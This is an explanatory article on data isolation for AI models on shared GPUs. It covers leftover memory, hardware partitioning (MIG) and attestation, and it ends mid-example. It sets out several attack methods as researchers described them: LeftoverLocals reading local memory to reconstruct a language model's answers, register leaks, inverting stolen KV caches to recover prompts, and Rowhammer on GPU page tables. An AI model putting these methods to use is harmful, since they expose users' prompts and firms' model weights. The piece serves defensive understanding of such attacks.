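# Isolation on shared AI accelerators: leftover GPU memory, hardware partitioning and attestation in confidential computing

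## How AI workloads share a GPU, and who might read their data

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of small calculations in parallel, and most large AI models run on one or more of them. Few people who use these models own the hardware. They rent GPUs from a cloud company or send text to a model that another firm serves. GPU isolation means the hardware and software measures that protect one customer's data from other customers of the same chip and, in newer designs, from whoever runs the machine.

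Cloud companies share GPUs because idle ones are expensive. Utilisation in data centres can fall as low as 10% for inference, the work of running a trained model, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025). A tenant is any customer or workload that uses a GPU which others also use, at the same time or later. Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service for running packaged programs in the cloud, lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU, according to *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024). Tenants can take turns in short time slices. They can also run simultaneously, either through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which divides the compute units but leaves memory as a common pool, or through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each tenant a hardware partition. A cloud company can also rent the whole GPU to one customer after another.

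### The path of a prompt

Before a user's question reaches a language model on a rented server, the serving program loads the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It reads them from disk into the server's main memory, then copies them into the GPU's own memory. DeepSeek R1, a large model with public weights, takes up 670 GB, according to *BOOST* (2026). An NVIDIA B200 holds at most 180 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, so these weights need at least four B200s.

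The question arrives over an encrypted network connection, and the serving program decrypts it in main memory. The program then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. This doesn't protect the text, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text.

To move the token numbers to the GPU, the program calls the driver, which is the software on the CPU that controls the GPU. The driver queues a copy, and an engine on the GPU fetches the data across PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices. This is called direct memory access (DMA) because the device reads main memory without the CPU's help.

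A device with unlimited DMA could read everything in main memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by checking every address a device uses against tables that the host's operating system maintains, and blocking any access the tables do not allow. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes how this works when the GPU can cache address translations. The GPU first checks its cache of recent translations. If the one it needs is not there, it sends the address over PCIe, the IOMMU walks the tables and returns a physical address, and the GPU then reads or writes at that address directly. The IOMMU therefore protects main memory from the GPU, but it does not protect the GPU's memory from the host.

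The token numbers are now in GPU main memory, beside the weights. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls this memory "global memory" because every compute unit on the chip can reach it. The CPU launches a long series of GPU programs called kernels. The first kernels replace each token number with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and later ones pass these lists through the model's layers. The intermediate results are called activations.

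Each layer also computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to work out how much that token should count when the model processes later ones. Recomputing them for each new token would waste time, so the serving program stores them in the KV cache. *Sangam* (2025) divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt and builds the cache. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it at each step, so the cache eventually covers the answer as well as the prompt. For DeepSeek R1, the cache takes about 1 GB per user at a context of 32,000 tokens, based on figures in *BOOST*.

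The GPU does its arithmetic inside its compute units. On NVIDIA's older A100, a read from main memory takes about 200 nanoseconds, compared with 140 from the L2 cache and 20 from the memory inside a compute unit, according to *PAT* (2025). Kernels therefore move data in small pieces through the L2 cache, into local memory, and then into registers. Local memory, which NVIDIA's manuals call shared memory, is a scratchpad inside each compute unit that the kernel fills and manages itself. During decoding, the weights have to be moved this way again for every token.

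| Memory | Size on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips | Who can reach it | What lies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | up to 180 GB (B200) | all compute units | weights, token numbers, activations, KV cache |
| L2 cache | 126 MB (GB200) | all compute units | copies of recently used data from main memory |
| Local memory | up to 228 KB per compute unit | one group of threads | pieces of weights, activations and KV cache in current use |
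| Registers | 256 KB per compute unit | one thread each | the numbers in the calculation under way |

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that local memory, though small, can hold the entire input to a language model's last layer. Someone who obtains that input and has the model's public weights can recompute that layer and read the model's answer.

After the last layer, the serving program picks the next token, copies its number back over PCIe to main memory and turns it into text there. The KV cache may leave the GPU too. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, can copy each finished block of the cache to main memory and then to files or object storage, according to *Building py-kvcache* (2026). *HBF Sucks?* (2026) describes moving the cache to solid-state drives as now standard, and DeepSeek documents a disk-based cache for its own service. Data from a conversation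 can therefore remain after the conversation ends, on hardware that GPU safeguards don't cover.

*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) presents several ways to reconstruct a user's text from a stolen KV cache. The simplest uses the fact that a token's key is k = xW, where x is the layer's input for that token and W is a matrix of weights. An attacker who has k and W can solve for x if W has an inverse. In the first layer, x is the token's embedding, which the attacker can look up to identify the token. This method works poorly on deeper layers and on many modern designs in which W has no inverse. In a "collision" attack, the attacker instead runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and keeps the one whose cache entry is closest to the stolen one. Both methods require the model's weights, which an attacker can download if the model is public.

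Activations from deeper in a model can also reveal the prompt. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Both kinds of data need as much protection as the prompt.

### Contexts, virtual addresses and page tables

When a program starts using an NVIDIA GPU, it gets a context. NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* compares the context to a CPU process because it has its own address space and the system cleans up its resources when the program destroys it. This cleanup releases memory for reuse but doesn't necessarily erase it.

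The addresses in a kernel are virtual. For each access to GPU main memory, a memory management unit on the GPU translates the virtual address into a physical one using page tables. Each context has its own page tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes their format. Memory is divided into pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. With a 2 MB page, the lowest 21 bits of the virtual address give the position inside the page, and the higher bits select an entry through several levels of tables. The entry holds the physical page number and some flags, one of which can make the page read-only.

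Only page tables separate programs in GPU main memory. The driver, which runs with high privileges on the CPU, writes these tables. A kernel cannot specify a physical address, so it can reach only the pages listed in its own tables. Two tenants can use the same virtual address and reach different physical memory.

This isolation depends on the page tables staying intact, and they are stored in GPU main memory. Lin and colleagues changed a bit in one of their own table entries using Rowhammer, which means activating neighbouring rows of memory so often that a stored bit flips. This gave them access to the entire GPU memory. The usual guard against flipped bits is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On GPUs with GDDR memory, the type common in workstation cards, ECC reduces speed by up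 to 10% and capacity by 6%. Lin and colleagues also found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on such cards.

Page tables do not govern local memory or registers. A kernel refers to a register by its number and to local memory by position within its own allotment, so there is no page-table entry to check. The compute unit allocates both from a fixed stock when a group of threads starts, and other groups cannot use that share while the group runs. After the group finishes, the same physical cells may go to the next kernel, which can belong to a different tenant. The cells still hold the old values unless something clears them first.

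Address translation protects the contents of the L2 cache, but tenants compete for its space, so a tenant can learn something about what the others are doing by timing its own reads. Researchers call this kind of indirect leak a side channel.

Page tables also don't separate users of the same program. A serving program normally handles many users' requests in one context, which the GPU treats as a single tenant, so only the program's own code keeps one user's KV cache apart from another's.

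### Four adversaries

**A tenant running at the same time** needs only ordinary permission to run GPU code and a place on the victim's chip. Its page tables keep it out of other tenants' data in main memory, but it shares caches, memory chips and often a driver with them. Where its kernels alternate with theirs on a compute unit, it can also look for data left in local memory or registers.

The data such a tenant has obtained in experiments varies widely. Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked from a separate MIG partition on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. By timing how the system moved memory pages between the two, they could tell which language model a neighbour was running and estimate the length of its prompt, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but does not consider it a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse. A prompt's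 length does reveal far less than its text. Lin and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys and language-model weights on an RTX A6000 with ECC switched off. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of image and other models in PyTorch from as much as 80% to zero. The victim's program keeps running but returns wrong answers, which could suit a saboteur.

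**The next tenant on the same hardware** arrives after the victim has left, so it can only read data that nobody cleared. It cannot learn anything from timing or corrupt results the victim already has. The weights would be the largest data it could recover, and the prompts, outputs and KV cache would be the most private.

**The operator** controls the physical machine, its host operating system and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The operator may be the cloud company, a dishonest administrator there, or an intruder who has taken over the host. On an ordinary server, the operator can use the hypervisor to read a customer's main memory and reach the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the operator may control the boot firmware, watch or change traffic between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware and move GPUs from one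 virtual machine to another. Encrypting files and network connections does not prevent this access, since a GPU can only compute on data that is decrypted in its memory. The risk is greatest for a firm that places secret weights on rented hardware. The operator can also switch the machine off, which no design discussed here tries to prevent.

The company that runs a model service could also read the prompts that users send to it. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters of machines, treats that company's own staff as untrusted.

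**A person with physical access** can attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, swap memory modules or use debugging ports. Designers disagree about how much of this to defend against. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may have physical access to the host, and exclude only elaborate attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. *C8s* assumes that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the silicon, and cites three attacks from 2024 and 2025 (BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) that succeeded through physical access. In a large cloud, the same company usually houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so a customer has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting its hypervisor. This gives reasonable protection against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but much weaker protection against a company that intends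 to cheat.

### Three terms for protection against the operator

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the system, so the operator should not be able to read what runs there or alter it unnoticed. Recent TEEs give up some resistance to physical attack for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains this for Intel's version, TDX. AMD's version is SEV-SNP. Both cover only the CPU side, so a GPU needs its own confidential mode to join the protected area.

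*Attestation* is how a chip proves what it is and what it is running. The chip signs a report containing cryptographic hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements, and a verifier compares them with published reference values. A customer can withhold prompts or weights until the check succeeds.

| Protection | Main adversary | What it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts and page tables | tenant at the same time | each program's pages in GPU main memory |
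| Scrubbing (overwriting memory before reuse) | next tenant | data left in memory |
| MIG | tenant at the same time | a partition's compute units and share of memory |
| IOMMU | tenant who tries to reach the host through the GPU | the server's main memory |
| ECC | tenant who flips bits (also chance errors) | correctness of stored data |
| Confidential virtual machine with GPU confidential mode | operator, and some physical attacks | prompts, outputs, weights and KV cache in use |
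| Attestation | operator who only pretends to have switched protection on | the customer's decision to send data |

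## What a finished job leaves in GPU memory, and how it is cleared

Memory remanence here means data that stays readable in GPU memory or registers after the program that wrote it has finished, not the charge that some memory chips briefly hold after a power cut. Researchers have recovered such data from main memory, registers and local memory. Most of their experiments used older or consumer hardware, so they are better evidence of how clearing can fail than of what a GPU rented today would leak.

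### GPU main memory

In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) used two small programs to test whether data in the main memory of NVIDIA cards leaks from one tenant to the next. The first program wrote recognisable strings to main memory and then freed it. The second allocated memory without writing to it, copied the contents to the CPU and searched them for the strings. Between the two runs, the researchers changed something about the machine, such as the user or the virtual machine. The virtual machines used passthrough, then the usual arrangement in GPU clouds, which gives a whole GPU directly to one virtual machine at a time.

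| Step between the two programs | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Another user takes over | strings recovered | strings recovered if the driver stayed loaded |
| Restart of the operating system | strings recovered | nothing |
| GPU reset | strings recovered | nothing |
| New virtual machine replaces the old one | strings recovered | nothing |
| Hard reboot of the whole machine | nothing | nothing |

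Only a hard reboot removed the data every time. A GPU reset did not clear memory by itself. Without a hard reboot, the result depended on ECC. ECC's check bits have to match the data they protect, so a driver that switches ECC on must first write to all of memory, which erases the old data. NVIDIA's persistence mode keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, so with that mode on, the driver didn't reload between two users and the strings survived even with ECC. Maurice and colleagues concluded that the clearing was a side effect of ECC, not a security feature.

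The virtual-machine test matters most to cloud customers. Under Xen and KVM, two widely used hypervisors, a new virtual machine recovered strings that a deleted one had written. Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on and persistence mode off by default, which should have prevented this, but a customer could turn ECC off to gain the 12.5% of memory it occupied. Maurice and colleagues described how an attacker might spread virtual-machine images with ECC off and then try to rent the same hardware after a victim. They did not attempt this because it would have meant renting many machines with no guarantee of reaching the right one. Amazon's security team told them it already dealt with such concerns before handing a machine to a customer, but gave no details.

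There is little public evidence on NVIDIA's later behaviour. In *When i release the gpumat from bufferPoll,but data is still in memory*, a thread on the forum of the image-processing library OpenCV, a contributor quotes NVIDIA's documentation for its allocation function: "The memory is not cleared." The driver may still clear it. In *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one contributor believed that newer versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, scrub freed memory before another program can get it. Gu and colleagues also describe scrubbing before reuse. The driver normally scrubs memory with the GPU's copy engine, and confidential mode requires the commands for this to be signed. These sources do not establish that every card and driver version clears memory.

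Some shared sites clear GPU memory themselves. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) describes how the LLSC, a supercomputing centre at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, does this. Assigning a GPU to a new user does not itself clear the previous user's data from its memory and registers, so the job scheduler runs the vendor's clearing steps at the end of each job.

According to AMD's February 2025 bulletin *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, a program running under Linux on many of its consumer Radeon cards and Ryzen processors could read what another program had left in GPU main memory. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel contains a fix. AMD lists its Instinct data-centre accelerators as not affected.

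### Registers

Pustelnik and colleagues tested whether a kernel can read register values left by an earlier kernel. They used an M1 MacBook Air, an iPhone X, a Samsung phone with a Qualcomm GPU, and a desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 2070.

Their attack kernel reads registers it has never written to and copies the values to main memory. Ordinary compilers did not produce such code, so the researchers edited the compiled program by hand. The attack kernel also had to run on the victim's compute unit immediately after the victim's own kernel. GPUs do not let programs choose a compute unit, so the researchers launched enough copies to occupy all of them.

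On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, any value left in a register could leak. The NVIDIA card leaked only values that the victim had also written to memory, and only those from half of each group of 32 threads. This still exposes neural networks, because the frameworks PyTorch and tinygrad run each layer as a separate kernel, which has to write its results to memory for the next layer to use.

Pustelnik and colleagues recovered small tiles of a window's contents from graphics programs and reassembled them in greyscale with an algorithm for solving jigsaw puzzles. They also recovered up to 44.4% of the output of an image-recognition network's first layer after a single run on the Qualcomm GPU, which was enough to see parts of the picture. On the NVIDIA card, they recovered text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with public weights.

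GPT-2 starts by adding two lists of 768 numbers, one for the token and one for its position in the text. There are 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so only about 51 million sums are possible, and anyone with the weights can calculate them in advance. The researchers put these sums into a lookup table and matched the leaked data against it in runs of 16, the number of neighbouring values that the NVIDIA card leaks together. They report reconstructing the tokens with 100% accuracy, at 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer.

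The attacker has to know which model the victim is running and have a copy of it. Pustelnik and colleagues got the NVIDIA result on a consumer card and tested no data-centre GPU. Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm reproduced the problem and said they were working on fixes. AMD was not part of the study, but it later published *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin that offers mitigations for its products, including the Instinct MI300X.

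The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites a study in which Intel's integrated GPUs also failed to clear registers and local memory when switching between programs. According to the survey, vendors have since patched many of the older leaks.

### Local memory and LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals is a flaw that lets one kernel read what another has left in local memory, the scratchpad inside a compute unit. Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024.

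The researchers ran two programs at the same time on each device. A "writer" repeatedly filled local memory with a known value, such as 123. A "listener" repeatedly launched a kernel that declared an array as large as local memory, wrote nothing to it, and copied its contents to main memory. The CPU then searched the copy for the known value. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, so the listener often ran just after the writer.

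The listener's kernel can be less than ten lines long and needs no special privileges. On Linux servers, it could read data left by other users and by programs in other Docker containers, which are commonly used to package and separate programs. The attack was impractical from a web page because WebGPU, the browser interface that gives pages access to local memory, zeroes that memory first.

| Vendor | Result of the test | Response by early 2024 |
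|---|---|---|
| AMD | leak on two Radeon cards and one Ryzen processor | still investigating a fix |
| Apple | leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | fixes in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad no longer leaked, the MacBook still did |
| Qualcomm | leak on two phones | firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | only zeros, but Google found a leak on other devices | fix in a driver release of December 2023 |
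| Arm | other non-zero values on three devices | Arm said they did not come from another program |
| NVIDIA | only zeros on an RTX 4070 | said its devices were not affected |
| Intel | only zeros on a small desktop computer | no reply |

Tests of NVIDIA GPUs show that clearing one kind of memory does not imply clearing another. The RTX 4070 returned only zeros from local memory, but Pustelnik and colleagues found that the older RTX 2070 leaked register values. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have fixed leaks from local memory because earlier academic work had exposed them.

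### From one kernel call to a readable answer

Sorensen and Khlaaf ran their main demonstration on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The victim chatted with a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models.

This GPU has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB of local memory. One listener call can therefore copy:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB

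The model has about 33 layers. If the listener runs once after each layer, it collects:

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB

Sorensen and Khlaaf call this the leak per query. By their arithmetic, it corresponds to one pass through the layers, and a language model makes one such pass for every token it generates.

Most of this data is of little direct use. Each layer multiplies large matrices, some of them hundreds of megabytes, and the listener captures only the pieces that are in local memory at the end, roughly half of them weights and half inputs to the layer. Over a full pass, the attacker gets about 80 MB of weights. A model of this size takes up several gigabytes, so the attacker gets far too little to copy it, but enough to recognise a public model and then download it.

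The last layer is the weak point because its whole input fits in local memory. During decoding, that input is a single list of numbers, about 4 KB, which the layer multiplies by a fixed matrix of about 128 MB. An efficient kernel keeps the list in local memory because it reuses the list many times. An attacker who steals the list can multiply it by the same matrix, taken from a downloaded copy of the model, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores reveal which token the model produced.

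Each successful theft yields one token, so the attacker has to repeat it throughout the conversation. A 400-token answer would require 400 of these lists, which total only about 1.6 MB. To find the lists in the leftover data, Sorensen and Khlaaf searched for 4 KB blocks of decimal numbers with zeros on both sides. In their tests, blocks like this nearly always came from the last layer.

They say the attacker could reproduce the conversation with "high fidelity", but give no accuracy figure. The errors they describe come mostly from timing. If the listener runs too late, it misses a token, and if it runs twice before the model has moved on, it records the same token twice. Sometimes it mistook other data for the last layer and printed a meaningless token. A slightly damaged list could also produce a word related to the right one. In one example, the attacker's text contained "Facebook" where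 the original had a different name.

The matrix routine in llama.cpp at the time did not keep the whole list in local memory, so for the demonstration Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with one that did. They argue that their version follows normal GPU programming practice and that a more complicated attack could work on the original, but they did not demonstrate that attack. The method also depends on public weights, so it would not work in this form against a company's secret model.

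LeftoverLocals is mainly useful to an attacker who is using the GPU at the same time as the victim. Each new kernel can overwrite local memory, so someone who rents the GPU an hour later would find at most the remains of the last few kernels. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought many cloud systems were probably safe, since providers usually rent out whole GPUs or divide them more strictly (the next section covers partitioning, which also splits the memory). They could not confirm this, because cloud companies publish little about how they share GPUs.

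### Who clears what, and when

No single component clears everything on a GPU. Responsibility depends on the kind of memory and on the moment.

| Moment | Who can clear | What gets cleared | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation or release of main memory | driver | pages that pass from one program to another | NVIDIA's documentation promises no clearing at allocation |
| Between kernels | GPU hardware, firmware or driver | local memory and registers | AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs left local memory uncleared; an NVIDIA card leaked register values |
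| Switch from one program to another | driver or firmware | local memory and registers | AMD's version is off by default |
| GPU reset | driver, when it loads again | main memory | in the 2014 tests, only with ECC on |
| Handover of a rented machine | cloud company or job scheduler | whatever its procedure covers | customers rarely see the procedure |

Clearing main memory at release is more secure than clearing it at allocation. If the driver clears pages only at allocation, the old data stays in the chips until another program asks for that space, and an attacker who can read memory without allocating it could still find the data. Maurice and colleagues built a method that bypassed the page tables by using the GPU's control registers to read physical memory 1 MB at a time. It needed administrator rights, and it failed inside virtual machines because the hypervisor did not pass the real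 registers through.

Neither choice protects users of the same serving program from one another, because the driver clears memory only when it passes from one program to another. Old KV cache entries stay in memory until the serving program overwrites them.

The traditional argument against clearing GPU memory was that it took too long. *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) lists 20 seconds for clearing 2 GB of main memory on an old GeForce card, though elsewhere it gives the same time for only 512 MB. Clearing 6 MB of local memory took 0.22 milliseconds. The paper proposed saving time by erasing only the pages that seemed to contain information. Extra circuits in the GPU would measure how varied the data in each page was, and the operating system would erase the pages with the most varied data.

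One test of selective erasure used images of text documents left in the memory of an AMD Radeon RX 470. Without erasure, text-recognition software recovered the documents with a similarity score of about 80 out of 100. Erasing the most varied 20% of memory pages reduced the score to below 10. Documents suit this method because much of a document is blank. Model weights and KV caches have few blank areas, so a GPU would probably have to erase nearly all of them.

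The old timings also look out of date. On the A10, a data-centre card, the user in the NVIDIA forum thread needed 300 to 400 milliseconds to allocate 16 GB after freeing memory. If scrubbing caused the whole delay, it ran at 40 GB per second or more, at least 400 times the rate on the old GeForce. At that speed, clearing the 180 GB of a B200 would take less than five seconds, which a cloud company can easily fit between two customers. Scrubbing is still too slow for a program that allocates and frees memory many times a second, so contributors to the thread recommend reusing allocations.

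### AMD's fix is off by default

Clearing local memory takes very little time, but it has to happen before another program can read that memory. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver for AMD cards, cleared local memory after each compute kernel when Sorensen and Khlaaf tested it. But it used a separate kernel to do this, so a listener's kernel could be queued between the victim's kernel and the clearing one. A safe design has to run the victim's kernel and clear its memory in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

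AMD eventually responded with a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The Linux version also clears local memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*. The driver lets one program at a time use the compute units and runs a small "cleaner" program before the next one starts. An administrator can switch this on for the whole GPU or, on chips that support it, for individual partitions. There is also a command to run the cleaner by hand, for example when a user logs out.

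The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it. AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once, and the slowdown grows with the number of programs. Clearing the registers causes a smaller slowdown, and AMD gives no figures for either. A cloud company that shares AMD GPUs to keep them busy therefore has a financial reason to leave the protection off, and a customer may be unable to find out whether it did.

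The fixes were also slow to arrive. In May 2024, four months after the disclosure, AMD released a host driver that separates virtual machines from one another on the MI300X, one of its main AI accelerators. The equivalent fix for the older MI210 came in June 2025, and AMD was still planning releases for some consumer cards for late 2025.

The other vendors' fixes came with new hardware or updates, and Sorensen and Khlaaf mention no setting that users have to turn on. Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data when the pair retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm's patch covered only some devices and depended on phone makers to distribute it. Google added protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, in January 2024.

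### Why a program cannot reliably clean up after itself

A tenant can try to erase its data from the GPU's main memory before leaving by allocating as much of that memory as possible and overwriting it with zeros. Maurice and colleagues tried this, then read the GPU's physical memory directly and found some of the old data still there. Free memory had become fragmented, and CUDA's memory manager had not given the cleaning program every piece. It works better for a program to overwrite each of its own buffers before freeing them, but this requires access to the source code and doesn't help if the program crashes first.

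Local memory is harder to clear because every kernel that uses it would have to write zeros there before it ends. Most AI programs call kernels from optimised libraries, and their users often don't know which kernels use local memory. Compilers may also remove the writes, since they delete instructions whose results are never used. Programmers can mark the memory to prevent this, but checking the compiled code is difficult because few tools can analyse it. CERT/CC, the centre that coordinated the disclosure, advises developers to install the vendors' updates and use the latest libraries.

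Programmers usually have no direct control over registers. The compiler decides which register holds each variable, and the GPU then assigns physical cells to those registers in a way the program cannot see. A separate cleaning kernel could receive different cells from the ones that held the secrets, or another tenant's kernel could run before it.

Pustelnik and colleagues found that a kernel could protect its data on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs by zeroing its registers as its last step, but this requires modifying the vendor's libraries or editing each program as it runs. The method did not work on the NVIDIA card, probably because that card leaks values the kernel has already sent to memory, so overwriting the registers afterwards does not help. Pustelnik and colleagues suggest that the firmware should clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. Only the vendor can make that change,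 because GPUs run only firmware that the vendor has signed.

Programs have even less control over caches, because the hardware decides what to copy into them and when to discard it. A program can read large amounts of other data to push the old copies out, but it cannot confirm that they are gone. Address translation normally prevents other tenants from reading old cache contents, with one possible exception. Fang and colleagues note that on some GPUs the L1 cache and local memory share the same hardware, and users can change how much goes to each. If the GPU does not clear cells when they change roles, a kernel could find another program's cached data in its local memory. None of these studies demonstrated such a leak, so it remains a possibility to test for.

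### What is known about current data-centre GPUs

No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for leftover data on current data-centre GPUs or checked what one cloud customer can recover from the previous one. The closest evidence comes from vendors. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that firmware on the MI210, MI300X and MI325X had failed to clean up some shared registers properly. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could have gained access to shared registers used by another. AMD found the flaw itself and rated its severity 4.6 out of 10. The fix dates from June 2025, so machines with up-to-date drivers already had it when AMD disclosed the flaw. The bulletin does not specify what data the registers could hold.

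For NVIDIA's data-centre chips, customers depend on the driver's scrubbing and the cloud company's procedures, with few published measurements of either. A customer can perform half of the 2014 experiment by allocating memory on a newly rented GPU and checking it for nonzero data. Any old data would prove that clearing had failed. If the memory holds only zeros, that suggests the driver clears the memory it hands out, but the customer still can't tell whether registers are cleared or whether the next tenant could read the customer's own data.

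Clearing the GPU does not remove the copies of a prompt in the server's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small public model, running partly on an NVIDIA GPU and partly on the CPU. The researchers put unique marker strings into the prompts and then searched the computer's main memory. They found nine markers immediately after one request, and could recover all sixteen after two more requests to the same program. A large cloud service might leave less behind, because the study concerns consumer software and part of the model ran on the CPU. But to erase a conversation, a service has to clear both GPU memory and main memory.

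## Dividing one GPU among tenants

Clearing memory protects a tenant from whoever uses the GPU next. When several tenants share a GPU over the same period, their protection depends on which parts of the chip each one has to itself. NVIDIA's GPUs allow five arrangements, ranging from tenants taking turns using every part of the chip to one tenant having the whole chip.

### Five ways to share a GPU

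By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns on the compute units, according to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues). A hardware scheduler gives each context a short time slice, then switches to the next. Page tables keep the programs' data apart in main memory, but all tenants share the caches, and no tenant has a reserved amount of memory.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run at once and limits how much compute and memory each program may use. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) points out that these limits are only quotas, since programs are not tied to particular compute units or memory banks and still share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. An error in one program can also disrupt the others, because MPS does not contain it. For this reason, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) argues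 that a cloud should never use MPS for customers who distrust each other. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe container platforms that use MPS to share GPUs between users.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) lets virtual machines share a GPU. A manager program in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed share of GPU memory, and each virtual machine runs its own driver. In NVIDIA's example, a 40 GB A100 is split into ten virtual GPUs with 4 GB each. The virtual machines take turns using all the compute units, in slices that last milliseconds. Under the default "best effort" policy they compete for time, while two other policies guarantee each one a share. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues could not find a cloud that used vGPU to share cards between customers. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists Microsoft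 Azure, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr as clouds that do.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) physically divides the chip, so tenants can run at the same time on separate compute units and memory. Passthrough of a whole GPU gives one virtual machine the entire chip until that machine releases it. The machine may still share PCIe connections and the links between GPUs with other virtual machines on the server.

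| Arrangement | Separated by hardware | Separated by software | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | addresses, through page tables that the driver writes | nothing more | compute units (in turn), memory pool, caches, driver |
| MPS | nothing more | quotas for compute and memory | caches, memory bandwidth, scheduler, video engines, driver |
| vGPU | addresses, as with time-slicing | memory shares, one driver per virtual machine | compute units (in turn), caches |
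| MIG | compute units, L2 cache banks, memory and the paths to it | one driver per virtual machine, if combined with vGPU | PCIe link, and some smaller parts described below |
| Passthrough of a whole GPU | the whole chip | access to the server's memory, through IOMMU tables | PCIe, and in some clouds the links between GPUs |

Operators can combine these methods. MPS can run inside a MIG instance. A virtual GPU can also use a MIG instance, which gives the virtual machine its own driver and its own partition of the hardware.

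### How MIG divides the chip

NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020. Depending on the model, a GPU can have up to four or seven instances.

When a kernel reads from GPU main memory, the request leaves the compute unit and crosses an on-chip network called the crossbar to one bank of the L2 cache. If the data is not there, the request continues through a memory controller to the memory chips. MIG gives each instance its own crossbar ports, cache banks, memory controllers and memory channels, so two tenants' requests should never share a path to memory. Compute units are grouped in large clusters, and each cluster belongs to only one instance. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that one tenant could not push another's data out of the L2 cache.

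*A100 Multi-Instance GPU* defines a GPU slice, the basic unit of division, as one slice of memory combined with one slice of compute units. A "GPU instance" consists of one or more slices plus some of the chip's special engines, such as those that copy data or decode video. An administrator can divide a GPU instance into "compute instances", but these share its memory and engines. Tenants who don't trust each other therefore need separate GPU instances.

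NVIDIA describes the set-up, which requires root privileges on the host:

1. Switch the GPU into MIG mode.
2. List the available sizes, called profiles.
3. Create the GPU instances.
4. List the profiles for compute instances and create at least one inside each GPU instance. Programs cannot use the GPU instance until this is done.

To get the full GPU back, the administrator destroys the compute instances, then the GPU instances, and then turns off MIG mode. A tenant inside a partition cannot change the partitions.

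### Splitting an 80 GB GPU

A profile's name includes its size. Thunder Compute, a GPU cloud company, explains that "3g.40gb" means three of the seven compute slices and about 40 GB of memory. The smallest profile on an 80 GB card, 1g.10gb, has one compute slice and about 10 GB of memory. At 10 GB per slice, the card has eight memory slices but only seven compute slices.

Suppose an operator has one large customer and four small ones:

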